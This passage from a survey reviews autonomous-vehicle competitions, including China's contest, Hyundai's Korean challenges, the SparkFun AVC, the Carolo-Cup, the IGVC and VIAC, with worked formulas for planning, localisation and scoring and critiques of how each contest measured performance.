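To choose the weights, *Research on an Intelligent Behavior Evaluation System* asked ten experts to compare the importance of safety, smartness and smoothness, counting speed as part of smoothness. The experts could answer with ranges, and their answers implied weights of 40–46% for safety, 31–33% for smartness and 22–28% for smoothness. A formula then turned these ranges into single weights of 52%, 35% and 13%. Smoothness ended up with about half the weight the experts' comparisons had implied, which seems to reflect the formula rather than the experts' preferences.

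The same study measures smoothness and control by comparing a car's path with an ideal one. For passing a stationary obstacle, it recorded a driver with ten years' experience and took the start and end of the manoeuvre from that recording. The car travels at 9 metres per second and has to move 3 metres sideways over a distance of 45 metres, which takes 5 seconds. A fifth-degree polynomial has just enough coefficients to fix the position, speed and acceleration at both ends. For the sideways movement y, it works out as:

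y = 3 × (10s³ − 15s⁴ + 6s⁵)

Here s is the fraction of the 5 seconds that has passed. After 1 second the car should have moved 17 cm sideways, and after 2.5 seconds 1.5 metres. Any deviation from this smooth curve counts against the car, even if it takes another safe path round the obstacle, such as moving over earlier and more gently.

#### Comparing formulas with referees

*Evaluation of the U-Turn Behavior of Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2016) reports that a formula ranked four vehicles from the 2012 contest in the same order as the referees did. Four vehicles can be ordered in 24 ways, so a match by luck is unlikely. However, the study appeared four years after the contest, when the researchers could have known the referees' ranking, and it covered only one manoeuvre.

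The organisers regard their testing methods as a main result of the contest. *China's 12-Year Quest of Autonomous Vehicular Intelligence* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) reports that the contests from 2009 to 2020 gradually gave them theories, methods and tools for collecting test data and evaluating vehicles efficiently, and that they used what they learned to improve the tests as well as the cars. This is plausible, given how much the tasks changed, but those changes also make it hard to measure how much the cars improved.

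### What one entrant found hard

TiEV, an electric car from Tongji University in Shanghai, came 11th of 25 in 2016 and 13th of 28 in 2017. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2018) describe the car in *TiEV* and are candid about its weaknesses. The foundation behind the contest also supported their work, but a mid-ranked team has less reason than a winner to praise the event.

The express road had more than 10 tasks and the urban course more than 20, with at least one every 150 metres on average in town. As in the Urban Challenge, preparing the map was part of the contest. Teams learned the exact locations of the tasks only 30 minutes before the start, but they could build their own map of the roads in advance. TiEV's software could map a 12 km route in half an hour. It could also combine maps from different days to remove a car that had been parked by the roadside on one of those days. The final score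 depended on tasks, traffic violations and time. Zhao and colleagues do not mention smoothness, although it was officially one of the four qualities.

TiEV passed most of the tasks without human intervention. Its first weakness was that it recognised only cars, bicycles, pedestrians and traffic signals, and treated everything else as a generic obstacle. It therefore treated a row of cones or a reflective triangle as something to drive around, whereas a human driver would understand that the road ahead was blocked. Boss had managed with even less object recognition on the simpler 2007 course.

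The second weakness was the car's dependence on a precise map of the lanes, whereas people can drive with an inaccurate map or with directions alone. A map can be out of date, and even a good one is useful only if the car knows its exact position. TiEV's planner therefore treated the mapped path as a hint, alongside the lanes and obstacles it detected. This helped with small errors, but a path that was several metres off could still lead the planner to choose a bad target.

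The third problem was abrupt steering, a side effect of looking for the best path. TiEV's planner searched for a new path every 20 to 80 milliseconds, and the car steered sharply whenever something disturbed the current one. Zhao and colleagues describe the ride as agile but uncomfortable and risky. They solved this by keeping the nearest stretch of the path fixed and joining each new plan smoothly to the end of that stretch, which steadied the car at up to 60 km/h, the contest's highest speed limit. The MuCAR-3 team also had to guard against swerving between paths.

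#### False obstacles and safe speeds

When the car braked hard, its simpler laser scanners, which had few beams, could register obstacles that did not exist. The software therefore kept a grid of 20 cm cells and combined the sensors' estimates for each cell by multiplying their odds. In a hypothetical case, one scanner gives a 70% chance that a cell contains an obstacle, or odds of 7 to 3. If nothing else is known about the cell, the estimate stays at 70%, below the 75% the software required to count it as occupied. If a second scanner independently also gives 70%, the odds become 49 to 9, or 84%, and the cell counts as occupied.

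In case the planner made a mistake anyway, two separate modules each computed a safe speed from the distance D to the nearest obstacle on the car's path:

v_safe = v_max × (1 − e^(−cD/v_max − d))

Here v_max is the highest permitted speed, and c and d are constants that the team chose. With an invented v_max of 15 metres per second, c = 1 per second and d = −0.4, the safe speed is 14.3 metres per second at a distance of 51 metres, 9.5 at 21 metres and zero at 6 metres. One module used the planned path, and the other projected the path from the current steering angle and speed, so the second could slow the car even if the plan was wrong. Zhao and colleagues report that TiEV seldom collided in their experiments.

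### A perception test on recorded video

The TiEV team could not have learned from a low place in the ranking which of these problems mattered most. For this reason, Behnke had wanted separate tests for subsystems, and the Chinese contest had one for perception. In November 2018, while the cars were driving in Changshu, 23 teams entered an offline competition in which their software had to interpret video from real roads. SIAT (2018), a research institute in Shenzhen, came third in detecting the vehicles ahead. The judges looked at accuracy and how well the software adapted to complex, changing scenes.

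An offline test is much easier to repeat than a drive because every team gets the same images, with the same light and traffic, and organisers can reuse them in later years. Teams also don't need a car, which may be why the offline test had slightly more entrants than the driving contest. But missing a vehicle in a video only loses a team points. On the road, the same error may matter a great deal if the vehicle is about to brake, or not at all if it is turning off. TiEV's trouble with cones arose only because the car had to decide what to do about them.

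## Hyundai's contests in South Korea

Hyundai Motor Group has held driving contests for South Korean universities since 2010. The first ones tested one full-size car at a time on a closed track. Since 2021 the company has also run several teams' cars on the same road at once, which makes the test more realistic but the results harder to compare. Hyundai provides money, engineers and, for finals with real cars, often the cars. In 2025 the best teams could skip the first screening when applying for its research jobs, so recruitment is clearly one of the aims.

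Hyundai's competition has gone by several names. Hanyang University's papers use the name Autonomous Vehicle Competition, which is also the name of a contest for small home-built vehicles run by the American electronics retailer SparkFun. Badue and colleagues list the Korean event as the Hyundai Autonomous Challenge. Hyundai itself called it the University Student Autonomous Vehicle Competition until 2021, when it became the Autonomous Driving Challenge, according to the journalist Lee (2021) in *Hyundai Motor Group and Seoul City Sign Agreement to Jointly Host*.

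The table covers the first two contests and those since 2021. Hyundai held others in between.

| Contest | Setting | Cars at once | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Paved and unpaved track | 1 | Hanyang University |
| 2012 | Closed track | 1 | Hanyang University |
| 2021 | Closed streets in Seoul | 6 | KAIST |
| 2023 | Racing circuit | 3 | Konkuk University |
| March 2025 | Simulated town and motorway | 1 | – |
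| September 2025 | Simulated town | 4 | UNIST |

### Seven obstacles and a crosswalk

*Introduction to Autonomous Vehicle PHAROS* (Ryu, Park and colleagues, 2012) is the best description of the 2010 contest, in which the team behind the paper, from the Korea University of Technology and Education, finished fourth. It describes a 4 km course with seven obstacles, each of a different type, and a crosswalk where the car had to stop. Twenty universities applied and 11 reached the final. China's contest had begun a year earlier, although Ryu and colleagues call the Korean event the first of its kind in Asia.

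Officials added penalties to each car's driving time. PHAROS, a converted Hyundai Santa Fe, drove the course in 8 minutes 52 seconds, an average of 27 km/h, but failed the crosswalk task. The five-minute penalty brought its official time to 13 minutes 52 seconds. Stopping at the crosswalk would have taken only a few seconds, so no team had a reason to skip the stop to save time.

The crosswalk also required PHAROS to use a camera. The car detected most obstacles with laser scanners, by comparing the heights of neighbouring points, much as MuCAR-3 had done at ELROB. This method could not detect painted stripes, which have no height. In *Computer vision at the hyundai autonomous challenge*, Cerri, Soprani and colleagues (2011) draw on their experience with SNUCLE, another car that completed the course, to argue that cameras are important for self-driving more generally.

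PHAROS could reach 60 km/h but could detect obstacles only up to 30 metres ahead, a distance it covered in 1.8 seconds at top speed. To stop within that distance, it would have had to brake hard, at 4.6 metres per second squared, from the instant it detected the obstacle, leaving no time for the software to react. Ryu and colleagues list the short detection range and the inability to deal with moving obstacles among the car's main weaknesses. The course seems to have tested the detection range but not the handling of moving obstacles.

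### A1 and its distributed computers

Hanyang's car, A1, won in 2010 and 2012. According to Ryu and colleagues, the 2010 car was a Hyundai Tucson with five laser scanners, none of them the costly 3D type that Boss carried in the Urban Challenge.

The 2012 contest took place in September and seems to have been much more like driving in a town. The Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST, 2021) published a diagram of a car that was probably its entry. The software had to detect other cars, cones, roadblocks, a toll bar, crosswalks, traffic lights and parking lines. One of the car's lasers scanned vertically to find the toll bar, presumably because a level scan could pass above or below a thin horizontal bar. A1 completed all the missions.

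*Overall reviews of autonomous vehicle a1* (2013) divides A1's system into localisation, perception, planning and control. Chu, Han and colleagues (2011) explain in *Development of an Autonomous Vehicle* that Hanyang's engineers built the system from electronic control units and in-vehicle networks instead of running it all on one powerful computer. The same kinds of parts run the brakes and engine of an ordinary car.

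Distributing the software this way divides the computing load, so a burst of laser data cannot delay the steering program. It also limits the damage from a fault, because the other units keep running when one crashes. If a perception unit fails, the others cannot replace it, but they can detect that its messages have stopped and halt the car.

PHAROS had a similar design, with six computers and no central program. Ryu and colleagues explain that a central program would have been a single point of failure. They add that separate modules could run on different operating systems, and that their programmers had to agree only on each module's inputs and outputs. If the path planner stopped sending data, another module halted the car.

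A distributed system depends on its messages arriving on time. Hanyang's laboratory had already studied FlexRay, a car network that can give each unit a fixed time slot in a repeating cycle. If the cycle were, for example, 5 milliseconds, a message would wait at most 5 milliseconds for its slot, during which a car at 60 km/h moves 8 cm. For data passing through four units in turn, the waits could total up to 20 milliseconds, or 33 cm. Distributing the system causes this delay, but the engineers know its upper limit and can allow for it.

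#### Planning along a bent road

A1's planner described positions by their distance along the road and their sideways distance from its centre line. Every road is straight in these coordinates, so the planner only had to vary the sideways distance smoothly to pass an obstacle, whether on a bend or a straight. Chu, Kim and Sunwoo (2012) used the curvature and risk of the resulting path to set the car's speed, as they describe in *Distributed System Architecture of Autonomous Vehicles and Real-Time Path Planning*.

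The curvature has to be worked out in ordinary coordinates, because the road coordinates hide it. For a path that stays a distance q to the inside of a bend with radius R, the true radius is:

r = R − q

On a bend with a radius of 40 metres, a path 3 metres to the inside has a radius of 37 metres. If sideways acceleration is limited to 2 metres per second squared, the car can take the centre line at 8.9 metres per second but the inside path at only 8.6 metres per second.

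A1 used this kind of planning on roads. In open areas without lanes, it searched a graph of possible paths, much as Boss had switched to a separate planner in car parks.

### Six cars in Seoul in 2021

In 2021 Hyundai and the city of Seoul moved the contest to the streets of Sangam, a district of tall office buildings and broadcasting studios. Twenty-three teams from 18 universities entered. The qualifying round was a time trial in a simulator, where the tasks included overtaking a slow vehicle, handling another that cut in, getting past an accident and crossing a junction without signals. The best six teams each received an electric Kia Niro and 50 million won to prepare it.

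The final took place on 29 November, on a 4 km section with controlled traffic. *Hyundai Motor Group and Seoul City Host the '2021 Autonomous Driving Challenge'* (Yu, 2021) reports that all six cars drove at once, unlike in earlier contests, where cars had driven one at a time. Each car carried a driver and an evaluator in case of emergency, so these were supervised autonomous runs by ELROB's definitions.

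The cars had to follow the designated course, avoid obstacles, overtake where necessary and obey traffic law at junctions. Each car sent its position and speed to a roadside system, which sent back the name of the junction, the state of the signal and the time left until it changed, so the cars did not have to recognise traffic lights by camera.

#### What other teams' software adds

In Sangam, the traffic around each car included five cars running other teams' software. Nobody had scripted their behaviour, and they could react to what the car did. Each car therefore had to predict what other robots would do, as in the Urban Challenge. On an empty track, by contrast, obstacles stay where the organisers put them and are the same for every team.

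The disadvantage is that each team takes a different test. KAIST's car, for example, only had to get past the other teams' cars. A good car may also lose time behind a bad one. If a car that would drive at 30 km/h gets stuck for 500 metres behind one doing 15 km/h, it loses a minute, which is the difference between the second- and third-fastest times in the final. Repeating the race with different starting orders would reduce the role of luck.

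*Design, Field Evaluation, and Traffic Analysis of a Competitive Autonomous Driving Model*, by Lee, Seong and colleagues (2022) of the winning KAIST team, gives the results:

| Place | Team | Time | Traffic violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | KAIST | 11 min 27 s | 0 |
| 2 | Chungbuk National University | 13 min 31 s | 0 |
| 3 | Incheon National University | 14 min 19 s | 0 |
| 4 | Inha University | 12 min 31 s | 1 |
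| 5 | Sungkyunkwan University | 15 min 53 s | 1 |
| 6 | Keimyung University | 19 min 2 s | 7 |

Inha had the second-fastest time but came fourth because of one violation. If officials converted violations into time, the penalty must have been more than 1 minute 48 seconds, which was Inha's lead over Incheon. Ranking the cars by violations first and using time only to break ties would give the same order. KAIST would have won whatever the penalty. The results do not include the number of driver interventions.

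### How KAIST's car overtook

KAIST's car overtook other teams four times. It also drove without GPS, which is unreliable among tall buildings. The software matched lidar points to a 3D map that the team had built beforehand, using only the part of the map around the car to save time. Between matches, it estimated the car's movement from successive lidar scans. In tests, the combined method had an average error of 6 cm, compared with about 1 metre for the movement estimate alone. Ordinary map matching lost the car's position after a left turn. If matching failed, the car could follow lane markings that its cameras detected, and if that failed too, it stopped.

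The software normally followed the original route. When something blocked the way, it considered overtaking on a path around the obstruction, but it kept to the route if the car was about to turn at a junction, and stayed in its current lane if another vehicle was alongside. The software also timed how long the car had stood still, excluding time spent at red lights. Once that time was long enough, it treated the car as stuck and tried the path around.

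Speed was a separate problem. Ordinary adaptive cruise control adjusts to the vehicle directly ahead, so a car using it slows down behind the vehicle it is trying to pass. KAIST's software therefore computed two speeds, v_own for the traffic ahead in its own lane and v_new for the traffic ahead in the lane it was moving into. It blended them according to position:

v = (a × v_new + b × v_own) / (a + b)

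Here a is the distance from the car's own lane and b the distance from the new lane. The software did this calculation for the car's present position, giving v_now, and for the end of its planned path, giving v_end. It then combined the two results:

v_command = τ × v_end + (1 − τ) × v_now

The constant τ, between 0 and 1, sets how aggressively the car overtakes. Suppose the lanes are 3 metres apart, traffic in the car's own lane allows 4 metres per second and the new lane allows 10.

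| Position of the car | v_now | v_end | Command, τ = 0 | Command, τ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still behind the slow car | 4 | 10 | 4 | 8.5 |
| 1 m towards the new lane | 6 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| In the new lane | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With τ at 0.75, the car starts to speed up before it has left its lane, so it has to complete the lane change promptly. In simulation, a τ of 1 let the car overtake almost without slowing down. The team chose 0.75 for the road because real sensors provide less information than a simulator.

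### What the position records show

Every car had to send its position to the roadside system, so Lee and colleagues could compare where the teams drove. They had usable records from five of the six teams. Their main measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly one car's pattern of positions predicts another's and is zero when the patterns are identical. It ranged from 13.3 to 14.3 between KAIST and the other teams, but only from 0.1 to 0.9 among the others.

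Lee and colleagues present the difference partly as support for their design. But they also give a simpler explanation: KAIST took its positions from its own map, while the other teams used GPS, and this shifted KAIST's whole track. In one curve, KAIST's recorded track was on average 1.9 to 2.3 metres from each of the other four. The divergence is very sensitive to such a shift, because two narrow tracks side by side hardly overlap even if they have the same shape. The high figures may therefore be due more to the maps than to the driving.

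The similarity among the other four is better evidence. Cars that all look for a short, legal route with few lane changes tend to choose the same line. Lee and colleagues conclude that this created conflicts that slowed the teams down. That is plausible, but the comparison covers only where the cars drove, not when, and two cars can use the same line a minute apart without getting in each other's way. Measuring the conflicts would require matching the records by time and counting how often one car held up another. Lee and colleagues also say the race was decided at curves and junctions.

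### From the circuit to the simulator

In 2023 Hyundai stopped using safety drivers and moved the final to a racing circuit in Yongin. The Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Group Hosts '2023 Autonomous Driving Challenge' Virtual Division Competition* (2023) reports that Hyundai also added a virtual division so that more students could take part.

Three electric Hyundai Ioniq 5s with nobody on board started together and had to drive ten laps of 2.7 km. They had to stay under 100 km/h until the fourth lap, and officials added time for speeding and for breaking the overtaking or parking rules. According to The Asia Business Daily's *"Autonomous Driving Race, This Excitement..." Hyundai Motor, World's First Unmanned Vehicle Racing* (2023), Konkuk won with a best lap of 1 minute 49 seconds, an average of 89 km/h. KAIST was the only other finisher because officials disqualified Inha's car for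 leaving the course. The circuit required faster driving than Sangam, which made it a harder test of control, but it tested traffic rules less because it had no junctions or traffic lights.

Both 2025 contests took place in simulators and required end-to-end driving, in which a trained AI system turns sensor data into driving decisions without the separate hand-designed stages of A1 or KAIST's 2021 car. The Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Group Hosts Korea's Largest University Student Autonomous Driving Challenge* (2025) reports that the company chose this approach because it believes such systems adapt better to new situations than rule-based ones. End-to-end systems also make it harder to trace a mistake to one component, which was already a problem in contests that tested whole cars.

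In March, 16 teams entered and eight reached the final, where each drove alone through a virtual copy of K-City, a test town in Hwaseong. The tasks covered motorway driving, a series of junctions and unusual events in town. The score combined points for completed tasks with penalties.

The September contest was harder in three ways, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Autonomous Driving Algorithm Competition* (2025). All the finalists drove at once, as in Sangam. They had to pass through randomly chosen waypoints, so teams could not prepare for one fixed route. The software had to run on a chip used in real self-driving cars instead of a desktop computer, which ruled out programs too demanding for a car. The winner was a team from UNIST, a science university in Ulsan, which had come third in March. *전정환 교수팀, 현대차 ‘자율주행 챌린지’ 우승!* (권, 2025), an article from the university, reports that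 the team passed every waypoint and handled the surrounding traffic without fault.

Hyundai does not seem to have held a contest in 2026. That year, a Korean government ministry and KIAPI, an institute for vehicle parts, ran the A1 Challenge Race for student teams with end-to-end systems. Despite its name, the race has no apparent connection with Hanyang's car. *"가상 트랙서 실력은 검증"…대학생 E2E 자율주행 AI, 실제 포뮬러로 서킷 달렸다* (안, 2026) reports that the best three teams from a simulated final in May transferred their software to real electric formula cars. In November the cars drove on the circuit in Yongin, first alone and then all three together.

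## Small vehicles: the SparkFun Autonomous Vehicle Competition and the Carolo-Cup

A small vehicle can test how well software follows a route, keeps to a lane and avoids obstacles, but it is much less useful for testing high speeds or detection of distant objects. Its main advantage is its low cost. *Data Bus* describes a converted model truck that cost about $650 and came third in a 2012 race for home-built vehicles, whereas Hyundai's finalists in 2021 each received an electric car and 50 million won to prepare it. Teams failed often, which they could afford because crashes are cheap too.

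### Once round the building

The electronics retailer SparkFun held its Autonomous Vehicle Competition ten times, from 2009 to 2018. Badue and colleagues list one year fewer. The early course was a single lap around the company's headquarters, about 270 metres, and vehicles had five minutes per attempt. Aircraft also competed for several years.

In 2009 the first car turned straight into a loading dock, according to SparkFun's *AVC Recap*, and only one ground vehicle completed the course. The table shows the results for ground vehicles in the years with usable reports.

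| Year | Entrants | Ground vehicles that finished | What stopped others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 16 teams, three of them with aircraft | 1 | The loading dock, a stream |
| 2010 | 13 ground vehicles | 4 | Kerbs, an electrical fault |
| 2011 | Over 40 teams | Not reported | Trouble getting a GPS position |
| 2012 | 34 ground vehicles | 7 or 8 | – |
| 2015 | 71 teams | "A handful" | The first bend, a spinning platform |

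One entrant, writing for Mbed (2012), estimated the 2012 figures. SparkFun blamed thick cloud, rain and snow for the GPS problems of 2011, although weather normally has little effect on GPS signals.

SparkFun's *AVC Recap* (2010) gives the most detail. The median vehicle covered a quarter of the course, slightly more than in DARPA's 2005 desert race, where the median was a fifth. Each vehicle had up to three attempts. Of at most 39 attempts in total, six were complete laps, three of them by one car, Autocrusher. But only a team's best time counted, so a crash after a good run did not affect its result. The winner, Tobor, finished its first run in 1 minute 55 seconds, then went faster and hit a kerb. The failure rate therefore reflects deliberate risks as well as poor driving.

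SparkFun's *AVC 2013 Rules* scored vehicles by their total points over three runs instead of their best time. A vehicle that finished within five minutes earned 300 points minus one per second. Every vehicle also earned 25 points for each of the four corners it cleared, 50 for driving through a hoop and 50 for clearing a ramp, even if it crashed later. Adding up the runs rewarded vehicles that worked every time. However, a car that crashed after clearing three corners, the hoop and the ramp got 175 points, so it could outscore one that completed the lap in over 3 minutes 45 seconds without the hoop or ramp.

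That year SparkFun also introduced classes, so that cheap vehicles would not have to compete against expensive ones. "Micro/PBR" was for vehicles that cost under $350 or fitted into a small box, and "Doping" was for those that cost over $1,000 or weighed over 25 pounds. Most others went into "Peloton", and there were separate classes for students and for machines that walked or rolled in unusual ways. Cost mattered little among the class winners. SparkFun's *AVC 2014 Recap* (2014) lists the Micro winner with 872 points, the Doping winner with 892, and the Peloton winner, Roadrunner, with 1,079.

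For the last contest, in 2018, SparkFun laid out a figure-eight track 16 feet wide between hay bales. A vehicle that left the track now lost all its points for the run. Completing a run without GPS earned 150 points, the equivalent of two and a half minutes of driving time, and getting past a group of barrels earned 20. A car could earn the larger bonus by repeating a memorised route, but it had to sense the barrels because the organisers could move them between runs.

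SparkFun's *AVC is Officially Retired* explains that self-driving cars were closer to reality and that the company wanted a new problem for its customers. Not all of its customers had wanted harder versions of the old one. In 2017 SparkFun offered a Logistics class with extra points for tasks done without remote control, but only one contestant attempted it, according to *AVC 2017 Recap* (2017).

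### Why small errors in position end a run

The usual method was to give the car a list of waypoints and steer from one to the next, which requires the car's position and heading. GPS supplies a position directly. Between GPS readings, or without GPS, the software can use dead reckoning, which adds up short movements:

x_new = x + s × cos θ and y_new = y + s × sin θ

Here s is the distance driven since the last update, measured by sensors on the wheels, and θ is the heading, from a compass or gyroscope. If the heading is wrong by an angle ε, the car drifts off its line as the distance L grows:

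sideways error = L × sin ε

On a 270-metre lap with four equal sides, a heading error of 2 degrees puts the car 2.4 metres off its line by the first corner. In Mbed's *Rover Robot wins 3rd place in 2012 Sparkfun AVC*, Data Bus's builder says the difference between crashing and finishing is a couple of degrees. The truck used GPS only for heading, not position, and combined that heading with the gyroscope's in a Kalman filter, a standard method that gives more weight to measurements with smaller expected errors.

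The car that placed second in 2012 also relied on dead reckoning. Its builder set the starting angle by sighting an electricity pole through a scope. *Minuteman AVC 2012* (2012) reports that a food truck then parked in front of the pole, so the builder switched to a tree, which another food truck also blocked.

GPS avoids this growing error but has errors of its own. *Savage Solder*, a blog about a car of the same name, reports a test in which the team left a cheap receiver on a roof for about 16 days. Even with a clear view of the sky, the measured position drifted by up to 2.2 metres over 45 seconds, roughly the time of a fast lap, in 95% of cases. The team reckoned that an error of more than 2 or 3 metres meant hitting something. The receiver's own estimate of its error, about 0.5 metres, was far too low.

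By 2015 the most reliable cars did not use GPS. According to Popular Science's *This Insanely Hard, Self-Driving Robot Race Takes Place In A Parking Lot*, Roadrunner won for the third year in a row by dead reckoning. Dead reckoning works well on a short course that the builder has measured beforehand, but winning this way is little evidence that a car could drive on an unfamiliar road.

#### Testing on recordings, and surprises on the day

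The Savage Solder team also tested its software without driving, by replaying about 30 minutes of recorded sensor data. It withheld the GPS readings for a set time, then compared the software's estimated position with the next GPS reading. After 15 seconds without GPS, the estimate was within 2 metres in two-thirds of cases and within 7.5 metres in 95%. The team concluded that the car could manage for 3 to 5 seconds without GPS. It could also rerun the same recording after changing the software and compare the errors.

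Recordings help only with problems similar to the ones they captured. *Savage Solder* (2013) reports one successful run out of five at two contests that spring, and three of the four failures had causes the team had never encountered before. The problems it lists include picnic tables that appeared at the last minute, a limit on the length of the GPS receiver's messages, and a cloud shaped like a hoop.

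The way the car looked for the hoop helps explain how it could mistake a cloud for one. The software found edges in the camera image, picked three points on one edge, drew a circle through them, and checked how closely the upper half of the circle followed the edges. It penalized jagged edges, such as those of trees, and repeated the process a few hundred times. A smooth, round cloud could pass this check. The detector had been working for only about three weeks, so the team had few pictures to test it on.

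Few cars could recover from a mistake. An entrant wrote in *avc 2013 lessons learned* (2013) that few cars stuck behind an obstacle even tried to get away. By contrast, Boss used its recovery system 17 times in the Urban Challenge final.

### The Carolo-Cup's miniature road

Cars at the Carolo-Cup can't use a memorised route or GPS, because teams don't know the track in advance and the contest is indoors. The Technical University of Braunschweig, whose car Caroline had competed in the Urban Challenge, founded the contest for students in 2008. The cars are a tenth of full size and drive on a black surface with white lane markings, some of which are missing. The lanes are about 40 cm wide, and Carolo-Cup's *Carolo-Master-Cup Regulations 2020* (2019) allow a car up to 30 cm wide, which would leave about 5 cm on each side.

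Up to 2013 the Carolo-Cup had three driving tasks. In the first, the car drove as far as it could in three minutes. The second added white boxes as obstacles, many of them in curves. In the third, the car had to park as fast as possible between boxes beside the road, ending within 5 degrees of parallel and at least 1 cm from the boxes in front and behind. The organisers have since added traffic signs. In 2020 the judges gave up to 300 of the 1,000 points for presentations of the design, including its cost.

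Officials subtract penalty metres from the distance driven when a car leaves the road, hits an obstacle, breaks a traffic rule, uses its lights wrongly or needs remote control. For example, with an invented penalty of 10 metres per mistake, a car that averaged 1.59 metres per second for three minutes and made four mistakes would score 246 metres. It would lose to a car that averaged 1.4 metres per second over the same time without mistakes, which would score 252.

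#### Five years of results

Berger (2014), in *From a Competition for Self-Driving Miniature Cars to a Standardized Experimental Platform*, compared the Carolo-Cup results from 2009 to 2013. The average distance driven without obstacles rose significantly up to 2011 and was then around 200 metres. With obstacles, it was about 140 metres in 2013. Among teams that had entered at least four times, the median speed that year was 1.59 metres per second without obstacles and 0.78 with them. The best team reached 2.17 without obstacles and 1.31 with them. The median parking time was 10.7 seconds, and the best was 4.4.

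In 2010 several teams took more risks, and the best distance was much longer than in other years. Ulm University instead reduced its penalties each year from 2010 to 2012, while increasing its distance enough to win the lane-following task in 2012. Berger concludes that reliability matters more than speed alone. The scoring rule makes this likely, but Ulm improved at both, so we cannot tell from its win which mattered more.

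Berger also examined the teams' presentations of their 2013 designs. All the teams used cameras to find the lane, three-quarters used infrared sensors for obstacles and half used ultrasonic ones. They reported ten algorithms for detecting markings and junctions but only six for obstacles, and none for cleaning up the obstacle data before the car reacted to it. Berger connects this gap with the results from 2010 to 2012, when the regular entrants received on average 94% more penalty metres with obstacles, presumably compared with the empty track.

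#### A simple lane follower

Berger's article explains the software of Meili, a car from Gothenburg that won the 2013 contest for newcomers, and develops it further. To follow a lane, the program searches outwards from the middle of a row in the camera image until it meets a white line. The difference between the measured and the desired distance is the error e, and the steering command is:

steering = 2.5 × e + 8.5 × (e added up over time)

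The first term corrects the present error. The second grows while an error persists, so it also corrects a steady bias, such as slightly misaligned wheels. In simulation, the car deviated most from the lane centre at junctions, where there are no lines to follow, and its peak deviation was more than four times the average.

To overtake, the car steers fully left until both infrared sensors on its right side have detected the obstacle, then right until both measure the same distance, which means the car is parallel to it. It follows the left lane until the obstacle is behind it, then returns by making the same turns in reverse order. To find a parking space, the program measures how far the car drives between the end of one box and the start of the next. The ultrasonic sensor takes a reading every 70 milliseconds, during which a car at 1 metre per second moves 7 cm, so a faster car needs a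 larger margin.

The Carolo-Cup went online in 2021 and 2022 because of the pandemic. TU Braunschweig's news page ends with the results of March 2022, and it is unclear whether the contest has ended. Cars of the same size now compete in RoboRacer, an international series with time trials and races. AutoDRIVE Ecosystem's *RoboRacer Sim Racing League @ ICRA 2026* describes a league for simulated cars at the series' 27th competition.

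### 550 of 600 feet

The Intelligent Ground Vehicle Competition, a Michigan contest for student-built robots, produced similar results on a slightly shorter course. In its main driving event of 2009, robots had to stay on a 600-foot outdoor course and avoid obstacles. None of the 30 ranked robots finished (Intelligent Ground Vehicle Competition, 2009). The best, the University of Delaware's Warthog, covered 550 feet, and the median robot covered 75.

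Warthog may have run out of time. Six robots have a recorded time of exactly five minutes, which was probably the limit, and at its average speed Warthog needed only another 27 seconds to finish. The third-placed robot covered 526 feet in just over three minutes, so it must have stopped for some reason other than the time limit.

Success at one task did not guarantee success at another. Princeton's Argos was the only robot to reach all nine waypoints in a separate navigation event, but covered only 75 feet of the main course. The winner of the design prize covered 200 feet, and Warthog came eighth in its design group. The contest continues, and the Intelligent Ground Vehicle Competition's *Official Competition Details, Rules and Format* (2025) scheduled the 33rd for May and June 2026.

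### What carries over to a full-size car

The best evidence that software structure carries over comes from Meili, though its software went from large cars to a small one. To connect its program parts, the car used software that Berger and others had already used on full-size cars. The team also reused a full-size car simulator by enlarging the miniature track tenfold. Only the parts that handle particular sensors and motors had to change. As a full-size team also can, the team used simulation to write and test programs before the hardware was ready, and then to check that later fixes had not broken anything.

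Lane following carries over to full-size cars in principle, since the geometry is the same at any size. Multiplying the best Carolo-Cup speed by ten gives 78 km/h, but speed doesn't carry over in this way because sideways acceleration in a bend grows with the square of the speed. This is why MuCAR-3 kept to gentler curves when it drove fast.

A miniature car travelling at 2.17 metres per second through the tightest curve, which has a radius of 1.2 metres at the lane centre, has a sideways acceleration of 3.9 metres per second squared. If speed and radius were both ten times greater, a full-size car would take a 12-metre curve at 78 km/h. Its sideways acceleration would also be ten times greater, about four times gravity, and it would leave the road. To keep the miniature car's acceleration, the full-size car could go only about 25 km/h, which is the miniature car's speed multiplied by the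 square root of ten. Stopping distance also grows with the square of speed, so a car on a fast road has to detect obstacles much farther ahead than these contests require.

The cheap sensors are therefore of little use as a fast car's main sensors. They can also fail at short range. One SparkFun entrant's ultrasonic sensors worked in a hotel room but missed the hay bales beside the track, apparently because the hay absorbed the sound. White boxes on a black floor are also far easier to recognise than pedestrians in a street.

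Small vehicles differ from full-size cars most in the consequences of an error. A couple of people had minor injuries at SparkFun's 2012 event, according to SparkFun's *AVC 2012 Recap* (2012). Payne (2013), in *sparkfun avc 2013*, reports that paramedics and an ambulance were on standby the next year. But most crashes only ended a run, and SparkFun let five vehicles race at once. Savage Solder came third in its class in 2013, although it completed one run in five that spring. A full-size car with that record would not be safe in traffic.

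## European road trials: VIAC, the Grand Cooperative Driving Challenge and PROUD

During the years of SparkFun's contest, a few full-size vehicles were driving themselves in ordinary traffic, with people close by who could stop them. The Italian laboratory VisLab sent four vans from Parma to Shanghai in 2010 and a car through Parma in 2013, but neither drive was a contest. The Grand Cooperative Driving Challenge, held in the Dutch town of Helmond in 2011 and 2016, was a contest in which entrants had to cooperate with their rivals by radio.

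### From Parma to Shanghai

The VisLab Intercontinental Autonomous Challenge (VIAC) began on 20 July 2010 and ended at the World Expo in Shanghai on 28 October. Its vans were electric Piaggio Porters, each with seven cameras and four laser scanners. Bertozzi, Bombini and colleagues explain in *VIAC* that no maps covered the whole trip, so the vans never used their route planner. For most of the way, as Deutsche Welle's *Driverless driving* (2010) describes, a van followed a human-driven vehicle, much like the convoys at ELROB.

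The follower combined images from three cameras into a 180-degree view, which kept the leader in sight on tight bends and steep hills. If it still lost the leader, it drove towards rough GPS points that the leader sent by radio, or followed the lane markings, as Broggi, Cerri and colleagues (2015) explain in *PROUD*. It used the leader's track only as a guide and adjusted its own path to avoid obstacles. In a 21-minute test around Parma before the trip, its path was on average 17 cm from the leader's.

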